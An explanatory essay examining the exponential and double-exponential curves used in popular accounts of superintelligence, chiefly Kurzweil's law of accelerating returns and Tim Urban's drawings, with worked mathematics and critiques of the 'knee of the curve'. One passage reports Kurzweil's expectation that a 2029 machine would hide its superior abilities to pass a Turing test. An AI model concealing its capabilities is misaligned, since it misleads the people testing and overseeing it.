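# Exponential curves in popular accounts of the path to superintelligence

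## What do the curves show, and where did they come from?

Popular accounts of artificial intelligence (AI) often describe its future in three stages. Narrow AI does one thing well, such as playing chess. General AI, or human-level AI, can perform any intellectual task that a person can. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is far smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. These accounts usually include a graph. Its line stays almost flat for a long time, then bends sharply upward and climbs until it is nearly vertical, and the present day is just before the bend.

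The curve goes back to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In a 2001 essay and a 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he collected measurements of computing and other technologies and explained them by a "law of accelerating returns": people use each generation of tools to make the next, so progress accelerates. Tim Urban brought the curve to a much larger audience through his blog, Wait But Why. The first of his two posts on superintelligence, *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), came out on 22 January. Four months later Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, wrote that the posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the topic since Kurzweil's book, though he thought many details needed correcting. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, also shared them with its readers, and Guan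 (2015), in a piece there titled *Wait But Why*, called them "a perfect primer for the layperson". Urban later told the same story at the Wharton business school, and Knowledge at Wharton counted Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans.

### Growth rates and axes

The shape of such a graph depends on how the quantity grows and on the scale of its axes. Linear growth adds the same amount in every equal period. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in every equal period, so the time it takes to double, called the doubling time, stays constant. S-shaped growth starts out like exponential growth, then slows and levels off below a ceiling. The standard formula for it is the logistic function.

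The table tracks three quantities that all start at 10. The one that follows an S-shaped curve would double every year without its ceiling of 100.

| Growth | Values in years 0 to 5 | Doubling time | Shape on an ordinary axis | Shape on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (add 10 a year) | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | Lengthens: 1 year, then 2, then 4 | Straight line | Rises, then flattens |
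| Exponential (double every year) | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 | Always 1 year | Curve that gets ever steeper | Straight line |
| S-shaped (ceiling of 100) | 10, 18, 31, 47, 64, 78 | Just over 1 year, then longer; no doubling is possible from above 50 | Stretched S | Almost straight, then bends level |

On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 90 to 100. On a logarithmic axis, they represent equal multiples, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line. A quantity that starts at *a* and doubles every *T* years has the value *y* = *a* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* years. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log *y* = log *a* + (*t*/*T*) × log 2, which is linear in *t*, with a slope that depends only on the doubling time. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is shrinking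 and the growth is faster than exponential.

Two charts in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) show how much the choice of axis matters. Both plot the same data, the number of computers connected to the internet (hosts). On an ordinary axis, the count looks flat until the mid-1990s, then shoots upward. On a logarithmic axis, which Kurzweil calls "exponential", it climbs steadily throughout.

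Two examples in his essay show why growth looks different on ordinary and logarithmic charts. During the 1980s the network grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years, and everyone noticed. The network quadrupled both times. On an ordinary chart 10 centimetres tall that runs from zero to 80 million, the growth of the 1980s lifts the line by less than a tenth of a millimetre, and the later growth lifts it by seven and a half centimetres. On a logarithmic chart of the same height that runs from 10,000 to 100 million, both periods lift the line by one and a half centimetres.

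Kurzweil's caption describes the boom as "perfectly predictable" from the logarithmic chart, which overstates what the chart shows. A straight line on such a chart shows that the growth rate has been steady so far, but a forecast must also assume that no ceiling is near. In the table above, the S-shaped quantity is 18 after one year and the exponential one is 20, so a forecaster with rough data could easily mistake either for the other.

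### Charts that plot measurements

The best-known chart in the 2001 essay plots 49 calculators and computers, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 and 1900 US censuses to the personal computers of the 1990s. Both axes are numbered. The horizontal axis shows the year on a linear scale. The vertical axis is logarithmic and shows price-performance, the number of calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys after adjusting for inflation.

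Kurzweil expected computing speed per dollar to form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the line curved upward. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He concluded that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially, a pattern called double exponential growth, and built a formula to match. A companion chart extends the formula through the twenty-first century, with $1,000 buying the equivalent of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. All the figures after 2000 are projections, and they also include the cheaper calculations used to simulate networks of neurons, which Kurzweil estimated at a hundredth of the usual cost or less.

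Similar charts in the essay cover memory, communications and the shrinking size of components, but none has intelligence on an axis. Kurzweil compares machines with brains by estimating how many calculations a brain performs each second. He warns that matching this number is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability, because the software matters too. Even so, the 2005 book relies heavily on the hardware trend. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he arrived at 2045 for the Singularity, his name for a period of technological change so fast that it ruptures human history. It finds that the date rests largely on extrapolated hardware and a guess at how much computation would upend society.

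The book also contains a very different chart, "Countdown to Singularity". Its points are milestones from the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how many years before the present each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The milestones fall close to a straight line that slopes down across billions of years. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), Kevin Drum pointed out that the line stopped some decades short of the present. He extended it and found that the Singularity should be imminent, not forty years away. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He argued that a forecaster may extend a straight line only if the quantity is on a logarithmic axis and time is on a linear one.

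Kurzweil's rule about axes is sound. The 49-machine chart satisfies it, but "Countdown to Singularity" does not. Its time axis counts backwards from today in powers of ten, so all of the future lies off its end, and the final stretch before "now" can be magnified forever. Kevin Kelly made the same complaint on his blog The Technium, saying that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the graph in 1800, he would have seen the climax arriving in 1800.

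The image of a vertical line also comes partly from Kurzweil. In the first chapter of his book, reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity is Near*, he predicts that before the middle of the century technology will grow at rates "so steep as to appear essentially vertical", though he adds that the rates will mathematically still be finite. Later cartoons show the steep curve without that qualification.

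### Drawings without numbers

In December 2014 Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning practitioner and former president of the competition site Kaggle, gave a talk on deep learning at TEDxBrussels, an independently organised conference under the TED brand. *The wonderful and terrifying implications of computers that can learn* (Howard, 2014) has drawn about 2.7 million views. In deep learning, layered networks of artificial neurons learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Late in the talk Howard showed a graph in which the line for human performance rises gently and the line for deep learning climbs exponentially and crosses it.

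Howard's commentary takes a few seconds. In the transcript on Amara, a subtitling site, he says that "we're here", at a stage when computers still look "pretty dumb", and that in five years computers "will be off this chart". He gives no unit for performance and no measurements for either line. This is odd, because earlier in the talk he quoted several test results, including a six percent error rate in image recognition, which he described as better than people manage. Because the chart has no scale, nobody could have checked his forecast when the five years ran out in 2019.

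Urban's first post opens with two drawings. In the first, a stick figure stands on a line that plots human progress against time. The line is almost level behind the figure and rises almost vertically just ahead. Urban asks how it feels to stand there. The second drawing removes everything to the figure's right, because nobody standing on a time graph can see the future, and leaves the figure on a nearly flat line. Urban writes that this probably feels "pretty normal". Futurist Gerd's *Must-read piece by Tim Urban (WaitButWhy)* (2015) reposted both drawings with image titles that name the axes as progress and time. Neither axis has numbers, and the line is not based on data. Progress has no agreed unit, so Urban half-jokingly uses the amount of change that would make a time traveller die of shock.

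He does give reasons for the shape. He argues that people who look ahead thirty years tend to expect a repeat of the last thirty. More careful forecasters extend today's rate of change, which is better but still too slow if the rate itself is rising, and one of his drawings compares these projections. He also borrows Kurzweil's point that a single technology follows an S-curve, so a few quiet years can mislead. He describes 1995 to 2007 as a growth spurt and 2008 to 2015 as a lull. These arguments explain why intuition fails for any quantity that grows exponentially, but they are not evidence that "progress" is such a quantity.

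A chart with measurements appears later, when Urban turns to Kurzweil's price-performance figures. ChatGPT Lab's *AI革命* prints Urban's account in English beside a Japanese translation. He writes that a 1,000-dollar computer had a trillionth of the brain's computing capacity in 1985, a billionth in 1995, a millionth in 2005 and a thousandth in 2015, on course to match the brain by 2025. A thousandfold gain every ten years means capacity doubles about once a year. Urban introduces the series with Moore's Law, which he states as a doubling every two years, but at that rate the gain from 1985 to 2015 would have been about 33,000-fold, not a billionfold. Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in capacity, which a curve drawn without numbers doesn't show.

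In the last drawing, a line for machine intelligence climbs to the human level, passes it and goes straight up. The vertical axis is intelligence, again without a scale. In his second post, on Wait But Why, Urban refers back to this drawing and says that machines that reach human level "might immediately do this". The same post reproduces Howard's graph and names people who agree with it, including Kurzweil, and people who don't, including the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the psychologist Gary Marcus.

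Some graphs of AI overtaking people are based on data. Our World in Data's *Brief history of AI* plots results from tests that range from handwriting recognition to language understanding. In each test, the first AI system's score is set to –100 and the human score to zero, so a line crosses zero when AI overtakes the human score. The slopes mean less because they depend on how weak the first system was. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used the Epoch Capabilities Index for a more recent overview in *Import AI 458*. The index combines more than 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Clark wrote that the rising lines gave him "a sense of vertigo". Other people saw only "a bunch of lines going up", so he then listed what the systems had done, such as passing a bar exam and reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

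### Two claims on one curve

Urban describes an AI that tries to improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes it better at improving itself, so the next step is larger and comes sooner, until the system is far more intelligent than any person. Writers on AI call this an intelligence explosion. Urban connects his curves of human progress and machine intelligence by calling it "the ultimate example of The Law of Accelerating Returns", in a passage quoted by Kottke (2015) in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*.

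The sentence treats two claims as one. Kurzweil's law is that technology in general has long grown exponentially or faster and will continue to do so. The intelligence explosion is the idea that AI's growth will abruptly speed up when it reaches human level. Measured series such as the 49 machines are evidence about the first claim. They provide little evidence about the second, which depends on how much AI can contribute to its own improvement and on whether each further improvement is harder to find. Urban himself reports the doubters' view that the difficulty rises exponentially and cancels the gain.

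Under steady exponential growth, nothing special happens at the human level. If machines double in power every year, they take ten years to go from a thousandth of the brain's capacity to all of it, and ten more to reach a thousand times as much. Urban's most vivid scenario is far faster. A computer reaches the understanding of a four-year-old child, produces a unified theory of physics within the hour, and 90 minutes later is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. Even on the generous assumption that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power, one doubling a year would take more than 17 years to multiply it by 170,000. The leap therefore has to account for all of the extra speed in Urban's scenario.

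Kurzweil also makes a version of both claims and argues for them separately. In 2001 he wrote that a computer that attains human intelligence "will necessarily soar past it", because machines can copy skills to one another in seconds, run far faster than neurons and remember perfectly. Those advantages are a reason to expect machines to overtake people, but they do not determine how long that will take. Howard's talk has the same two parts. The exponential line on his graph comes from his statement about deep learning. He adds only afterwards that better computers will build better computers, so that this revolution, unlike the industrial one, "never settles down".

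The expert opinion Urban reports did not favour the vertical line either. In 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked hundreds of AI researchers how likely superintelligence was to arrive within two years of human-level AI, and within thirty. The median answers were 10 percent and 75 percent. Urban guessed from these figures that the typical respondent would have given even odds of it arriving within about 20 years, and he used that guess to date superintelligence to 2060.

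## What does the law of accelerating returns claim, and how is it derived?

Kurzweil presents his law as a fact about evolution, with computers as its best-measured example. In the 2001 essay, he starts from positive feedback, in which the more capable methods produced by one stage of evolution help create the next, so each stage comes sooner than the last. Primitive cells took billions of years to appear, the Cambrian burst of new animal body plans took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. After that, the feedback worked through tools instead of genes. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, illustrates this with computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, and now they design new ones on workstations that work out many of the details.

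Feedback alone gives ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil attributes the rise in the growth rate itself to increasing investment. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, and he calls the result a "second level of exponential growth".

Kurzweil also needs to explain why growth does not stop when a technology matures. He calls one approach to a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip, a paradigm. In his account, a paradigm delivers exponential growth until its potential runs out, and then a new one takes over. He counts five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer hold a vacuum, and by about 1960 transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. He expected transistor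 shrinking to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

Critics often object that every exponential runs out of resources, as rabbits do some time after reaching a new habitat. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on the tools it has already made and on the variety in its surroundings, and that both are "relatively unbounded". He accepts that matter and energy set a limit but puts it a couple of centuries away. His reply explains why growth could continue, but it doesn't guarantee that the next paradigm will arrive on time. The evidence for that is a short list of past paradigm shifts, four of them in computing.

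### The model

The essay includes a small mathematical model. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, restates it more carefully. In the model, *V* is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and *W* is the stock of knowledge about how to design and build computers.

The model assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, *V* = *c*₁*W*, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*. Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which makes its growth exponential: *W* = *W*₀e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*), where *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start. If *c*₁*c*₂ is 0.17 a year, both knowledge and computing power double about every four years, forever.

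Kurzweil's 49 machines did not behave like that, because their doubling times shrank. So he adds *N*, the amount that people spend on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially at its own steady rate: *N* = *c*₃e^(*gt*). Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending times computing power. Writing *k* for *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃, the equation becomes

d*W*/d*t* = *k*e^(*gt*) × *W*.

The growth rate of knowledge is now *k*e^(*gt*), which itself grows exponentially. Integrating both sides gives

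*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*k*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)],

where exp[*x*] means e^*x*. This is a double exponential. Doubling times get steadily shorter, yet *W* is finite at every date.

The derivation in the 2001 essay ends with a different formula, *V* = C*a* × (C*b*^(C*c* × *t*))^(C*d* × *t*), which Kurzweil describes as a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the exponent of C*b* is only a constant times *t*². The formula's growth rate therefore rises by the same amount every year, while the growth rate of a double exponential rises by the same percentage. The 2005 appendix corrects the error, which did not affect Kurzweil's projections because the formula he fitted to the data has the right form.

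### Why the model never reaches infinity

Kurzweil's verbal argument is that spending grows because computers improve, but in the model it grows at a fixed rate whatever happens to computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through alternative assumptions in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He supposed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power then grows with the square of knowledge, and so does the rate at which new knowledge appears.

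That gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. If knowledge starts out growing at 5 percent a year, it doubles after 10 years, again after 5 more and again after 2.5 more, and the formula becomes infinite in year 20. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec was surprised that merely changing the exponent from 1 to 2 had this effect. Any exponent above 1 has the same effect, but the date is later the closer the exponent is to 1.

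Kurzweil's appendix includes several of these equations, but he rejects them because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the trends to date match a double exponential. The objection about infinity rules out only the last moments of a hyperbolic curve, which could still describe the decades before them.

Kurzweil also describes *V* = *c*₁*W* as a conservative assumption, since independent innovations multiply one another's effects. For example, a better circuit, a better wiring method and a better processor layout each make a computer several times faster. But if every new piece of knowledge multiplied computing power, *V* would grow exponentially with *W*, and Moravec found that this too leads to infinity. He then tried much weaker versions, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, but these also led to infinity.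 Kurzweil's double exponential therefore falls in a narrow range between ordinary exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Small changes to the assumptions can produce either of these instead, and the model gives no independent reason to expect growth to stay between them.

The appendix also derives a double exponential by assuming that knowledge benefits from a network effect and grows at the rate *W* + *W* ln *W*. It gives the solution as exp(e^*t*). The correct solution is Moravec's, exp(e^*t* − 1), which is also a double exponential.

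### The formula he fitted

To turn the model into dates, Kurzweil fitted a curve to the twentieth-century machines. With *S* for the calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys, it is

*S* = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so 1,000 dollars bought one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, so the same amount bought about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The growth rate comes from differentiating the exponent. The table applies the formula to several years.

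| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 1.2 times | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 1.4 times | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.8 times | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 2.1 times | 11 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 2.2 times | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.7 times | 8 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.8 times | 8 months |

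These figures agree with his two landmark dates. In 2023 the formula gives about 10^16 calculations per second, his 2005 estimate for one brain, and in 2049 about 10^26, his estimate for ten billion brains.

Under Kurzweil's formula, computing speed per dollar grows 2.7-fold in 2045, the year he gives for the Singularity, compared with 1.8-fold in 2000. This is faster growth, but not a vertical line. Going from the computing power of one human brain to that of ten billion takes 26 years. The 170,000-fold leap that Urban describes as taking 90 minutes would take about 14 years at the formula's pace. Computing power would not double every month until about 2218, when the formula predicts that 1,000 dollars would buy more than 10^280 calculations per second, a number with no physical meaning.

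In his 2006 reply to Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil compares the Singularity to a black hole's event horizon, which is hard for an outsider to see past, rather than to a point of infinite density. In his account, growth only looks vertical to people whose brains have not been enhanced. Whether growth of 2.7 times a year would look that way depends on people and institutions, so it cannot be determined from the formula.

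### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil bases his most striking claims about pace on what he calls the paradigm-shift rate, the overall speed of technical progress, rather than on this formula. He says this rate doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the speed of the year 2000, with the first 100 of those years taking only 25 calendar years. The 2001 essay puts the whole twentieth century at 25 years of progress at that speed, and the 2004 restatement puts it at 20.

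If the speed of progress is 1 in the year 2000 and doubles every ten years, the progress after *T* years, measured in years at the 2000 rate, is (10/ln 2) × (2^(*T*/10) − 1). That gives about 14,800 years of progress over the twenty-first century, not Kurzweil's 20,000. The first 100 years of progress take about 30 calendar years, and the whole twentieth century contributes about 14 years of progress. Kurzweil's figures appear if each decade is credited with the speed it reaches at its end. The twenty-first century then contributes 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years, the first 100 years of progress take exactly 25 calendar years, and the twentieth century contributes 20 years. This shortcut overstates the total for each century by nearly 40 percent.

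He can defend the larger figure, because he adds in parentheses that the rate of acceleration is itself growing. A slight increase is enough, since a speed that doubles every nine and a half years instead of every ten gives 20,000 years of progress in the century. But if the speed doubles every twelve years, the total drops to about 5,600 years, and nobody has a unit of progress precise enough to tell these doubling times apart.

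The ten-year doubling also conflicts with Kurzweil's own history. He writes that a paradigm shift took a century or two in the year 1000 and takes only a few years now. If shifts take three years now and the time has halved every decade, they would have taken about 3,000 years in 1900. So each doubling must have taken far longer than ten years for most of the past, and the figure of 20 years for the twentieth century, which assumes a doubling every decade, must be too low.

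Kurzweil (2005) writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that the next 20 years' worth of progress will take 14 years, and the 20 after that only seven. The historian Michael Bess objects in *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his own books, that this reasoning quickly becomes absurd if taken literally. He is right if each step takes half as long as the one before, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on adds up to 28 years, which would put infinite progress in 2028. But if the speed of progress doubles every decade, the successive steps take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their sum has no limit. Kurzweil's two steps are a fair approximation of this, and the absurdity arises only if a reader continues the halving.

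### What the argument takes for granted

The most important assumption in the model is that *c*₂ is constant, meaning every unit of computing adds the same amount of new knowledge. A calculation in 2040 must add as much to knowledge of how to build computers as one did in 1960. If discoveries become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, growth slows. For example, if new knowledge appears at a rate proportional to the square root of existing knowledge, *W* grows roughly with the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

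Kurzweil's fit is a reason to doubt that *c*₂ has been constant. In the model, the growth rate rises in proportion to spending. The fitted growth rate rose 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000, or 1.2 percent a year, so spending on computation should also have risen 3.4-fold. The 2005 appendix puts that spending at about a trillion dollars a year. Working backwards at 1.2 percent gives nearly 300 billion dollars in 1900, when computing meant little more than census tabulators and office calculators. Actual spending must have grown many times faster than the fit allows. If so, the model implies that each unit of computing has yielded less and less, and that extra money has made up most of the difference. The curve may still summarize the data well, but the mechanism Kurzweil offers for it does not match the growth in spending.

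The equations also leave out human engineers. Knowledge grows only in proportion to computation, yet Kurzweil himself says that people designed the first computers on paper. For roughly the first half of the century he fitted, machines can have contributed very little to the design of their successors. Most of the progress came from people, whose number and working speed do not depend on *V*. This weakens the model as an account of the past, though it could describe progress better if AI systems took over much of the design work.

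The argument then depends on treating computing power as a measure of intelligence. Kurzweil's 2001 estimate for the brain multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The 2005 appendix lowers this to 10^16, assuming that a computer need only reproduce what each region of the brain does. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10^19. He argues that such uncertainties hardly matter. Within his formula this is true, because raising the estimate a thousandfold delays the date when computers reach it by less than nine years, from 2023 to about 2031.

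In the appendix, Kurzweil then concludes from growth in the economy and in computing that machine intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a factor of billions before 2050, although the model has no variable for the software the computers run.

Kurzweil knew about this gap. He warned in 2001 that hardware would not be enough, and he called the software "even more salient". In an older essay reprinted in *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a page for the book's fifteenth anniversary, he admits that the software is the more controversial half of his forecast and writes that without it "you just have an extremely fast calculator".

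Kurzweil proposed to get the software by copying the brain. Researchers would scan it in ever finer detail, at first in frozen slices and by about 2030 with blood-cell-sized robots travelling through its capillaries, and would then reproduce the methods of each region in software. He thought the task manageable because the human genome, which guides the brain's construction, compresses to about 23 million bytes by his estimate, a small fraction of the size of Microsoft Word. But the genome does not describe an adult brain. Kurzweil says that it sets up a partly random wiring process and that experience shapes much of the rest. His argument about software therefore depends on the scans and the learning methods arriving on schedule, and the model has no equation for either.

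### What he kept and what he changed

AI did not develop as Kurzweil had expected, but the course it took partly supports his view. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) describes how researchers largely ignored artificial neural networks until the mid-2010s, when hardware became cheap enough to train large ones on large amounts of data. Cheap computing made an old idea workable without anyone having to copy a brain in detail. Hardware trends therefore have more influence over software than his critics allowed, though this does not establish how much software progress a given improvement in hardware produces.

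In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". The 2024 book makes a narrower claim, that *information technologies* such as computing get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. The 2001 chart curved upward on a logarithmic scale, but the new one, covering 1939 to 2023, shows what he calls a "roughly straight line", which means ordinary exponential growth. By his figures, a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as when the 2005 book appeared, and price-performance doubles about every sixteen months, slower than the eleven months the formula gives for 2023.

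Kurzweil still expects an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, a prediction he first published in 1999, and still puts the Singularity in 2045. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil reports that by May 2022 the consensus on Metaculus, a forecasting site, had also moved to 2029.

The later date, 2045, is harder to reconcile with the new chart. From 2023 to 2045, computing speed per dollar grows by a factor of about 220 million under the old formula, but only about 93,000 if it doubles every sixteen months. The reconstruction by AI Impacts shows that the 2005 book reached 2045 by combining what 1,000 dollars would buy in the early 2030s with the money that society spends on computation. More spending or better software could make up for slower hardware, but Kurzweil would then need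 a different argument for 2045.

Kurzweil's dates also imply a slower passage than the one in Urban's drawing, with sixteen years between a machine that passes for human in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He says that the 2029 machine will already be far beyond the best humans in most fields, and will have to hide this to pass his test. He expects people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s, which would give them thousands of times more mental capacity than biology provides, and many millions of times more by 2045.

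## Does exponential growth have a knee, a vertical part or a ceiling?

Kurzweil calls the point where an exponential curve turns from flat to steep its "knee". In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), the printed record of a panel discussion, he says that exponential trends start so slowly that nothing seems to happen, until there is "a veritable explosion as you reach what I call the knee of the curve". He thought many fields were reaching it then. In the first chapter of his 2005 book, he writes that the pace of technical change and the capacity of information technology are both beginning to reach the knee. A chart there labels the knee on a curve whose "capability" axis runs to 160, with no unit stated. Some two decades after the panel, he was still saying "We're at the knee of the curve", in a talk transcribed on *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page covering 2022 to 2025.

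An exponential curve would have given him the same impression in any year.

### A bend that moves with the chart

In *Accelerating Change and Societal Shock*, the investor Steve Jurvetson (2004) agreed with Kurzweil about the pace of technology, but in a comment under his own post he pointed out that an exponential has no knee. On almost any subject, he wrote, the knee seems to lie in the recent past, and if the chart is redrawn five years later, the knee will have moved forward by five years.

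One line of algebra proves him right. Let a quantity grow as e^(*kt*), where *k* is its growth rate. Then

e^(*k*(*t*+*s*)) = e^(*ks*) × e^(*kt*).

The left side is the curve *s* years later, and the right side is the original curve multiplied by a constant. Moving along an exponential therefore has the same effect as stretching the vertical axis, and fitting the axis to the latest value undoes the stretch. Charts drawn this way show the same curve for the thirty years to 2000 as for the thirty years to 2020. No point on the curve can be special, because a change of scale turns any point into any other.

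The same equation gives the place where the curve seems to bend. If a quantity doubles every year, 2^*t*, and the line seems to leave the bottom of the chart when it reaches 5 percent of the chart's height, the bend appears 4.3 doublings before the right edge, wherever the chart ends, because the line takes 4.3 doublings to grow from 5 percent of the chart's height to the top.

| Last year on the chart | Value in that year | Year in which the line reaches 5% of the height | Height of year 10 on a chart 10 cm tall |
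|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.7 | 10 cm |
| 20 | About 1 million | 15.7 | 0.1 mm |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 25.7 | 0.0001 mm |

The value for year 10 is near the top of the first chart and barely visible on the second. Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium that Kurzweil answered in 2006, makes this point with drawings by Philip Winston. The first drawing shows a curve of progress that turns vertical thirty years ahead. Winston then extends the curve ten years at a time, and each time the old vertical stretch looks flat and a new one appears at the right.

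A longer history also makes the corner look sharper. The flat stretch takes up 57 percent of the width of the ten-year chart and 86 percent of the thirty-year chart, although the growth is the same. Kurzweil now estimates that computing per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. Plotted on an ordinary axis, that growth will appear to have a knee a little under six years before the chart is drawn, whether that is today or in 2040.

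Another candidate for the knee is the point where the curve bends most sharply. The sharpness of the bend is measured by the curvature, *y*″/(1 + *y*′²)^(3/2), where *y*′ is the slope and *y*″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For an exponential, *y*″ is *k* times the slope, so with *p* for the slope the curvature is *kp*/(1 + *p*²)^(3/2). Setting its derivative to zero gives 1 + *p*² = 3*p*², and so *p* = 1/√2, or about 0.71. An exponential therefore does have a sharpest bend, at the point where the curve climbs at about 35 degrees.

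But a slope is measured in units of the quantity per unit of time, and whoever draws the chart chooses those units. The curve 2^*t* bends most sharply at year 0 if the quantity is counted in ones, at year 10 if it is counted in thousands, and at year 20 if it is counted in millions.

Kurzweil's fitted formula is a double exponential, so the proof does not apply to it directly. But the logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential plus a constant, so the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic chart, and where it seems to bend still depends on where the chart stops.

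### When a trend starts to matter

In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil grants that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but says that smooth growth in information technology still reaches a point where it transforms the world. His example is again the early internet. The 2005 book likewise defines the knee as the stage when a trend becomes noticeable. On this reading, which is the best defence of the word, the knee depends on when people notice or feel the effects of growth rather than on the shape of the curve.

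He illustrates it with a parable. The owner of a lake watches for lily pads, which double every few days. For months he sees only tiny patches. He goes on holiday for a few weeks when the pads cover less than 1 percent of the lake, and comes back to find the whole surface covered and his fish dead. Seven doublings were enough, since they multiply the number of pads by 128.

The lilies doubled at the same rate in the last week as in the first. There seems to be a knee because the lake has a fixed area, and the pads begin to matter only when they cover a good part of it. The lake's size also sets a ceiling, which the parable leaves out, since the pads cannot double again once they cover the lake. In the 2001 essay Kurzweil does the same thing with the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, and so on. By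 the end of the first half of the board the emperor owes about a field's worth of rice and starts to take notice. Kurzweil adds that computers had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings since the first programmable machines of the Second World War, so the world stood at the same halfway point. But the comparison has no equivalent of the emperor's farmland to set a threshold, and the count of 32 depends on which machine one starts from.

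A growth curve alone can't support a claim about the knee. Someone would have to name a threshold in advance, in the units of the growing quantity, and then show that people's lives changed when the quantity crossed it. For instance, a forecaster could name the amount of computing per dollar at which machine translation becomes cheaper than human translation, and then look at what happened to translators' pay when computing reached that level.

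At the 2002 panel, Kurzweil noted that electricity and the telephone took decades to reach a quarter of the US population, while the World Wide Web took only a few years. Jurvetson counted the years from a company's first product to a market value of a billion dollars, and got 47 for Hewlett-Packard, about 15 for Microsoft and about 2 for Yahoo. He called this a very rough proxy, and three successful companies are a small sample. Both comparisons suggest that people take up new technologies faster than they used to, but neither ties the change to a particular level of computing power. Jurvetson also thought that human behaviour changes far more slowly than technology and acts as "a governor on accelerating change". If so, when a trend starts to matter depends a good deal on the people adopting it.

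The repeated announcements of a knee are a further difficulty. At one doubling every sixteen months, computing per dollar grew about 33,000-fold between 2002 and 2022, so the same threshold cannot have been near in both years. Kurzweil could fairly answer that different technologies cross different thresholds, since in 2002 he was talking largely about biology meeting information science, and in the later talk about AI. There would then be many knees, each needing its own evidence, rather than a single bend in progress.

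### One smooth curve

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, describes the same growth without a knee in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He writes that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although "it's one smooth curve". This describes an exponential accurately. Ten doublings ago the quantity was about a thousandth of what it is now, and ten doublings from now it will be about a thousand times as much. The next doubling will add as much as all the growth up to today. The same is true at every point on the curve. Altman expects life on the curve to feel manageable, because people soon take each advance for granted and ask for the next.

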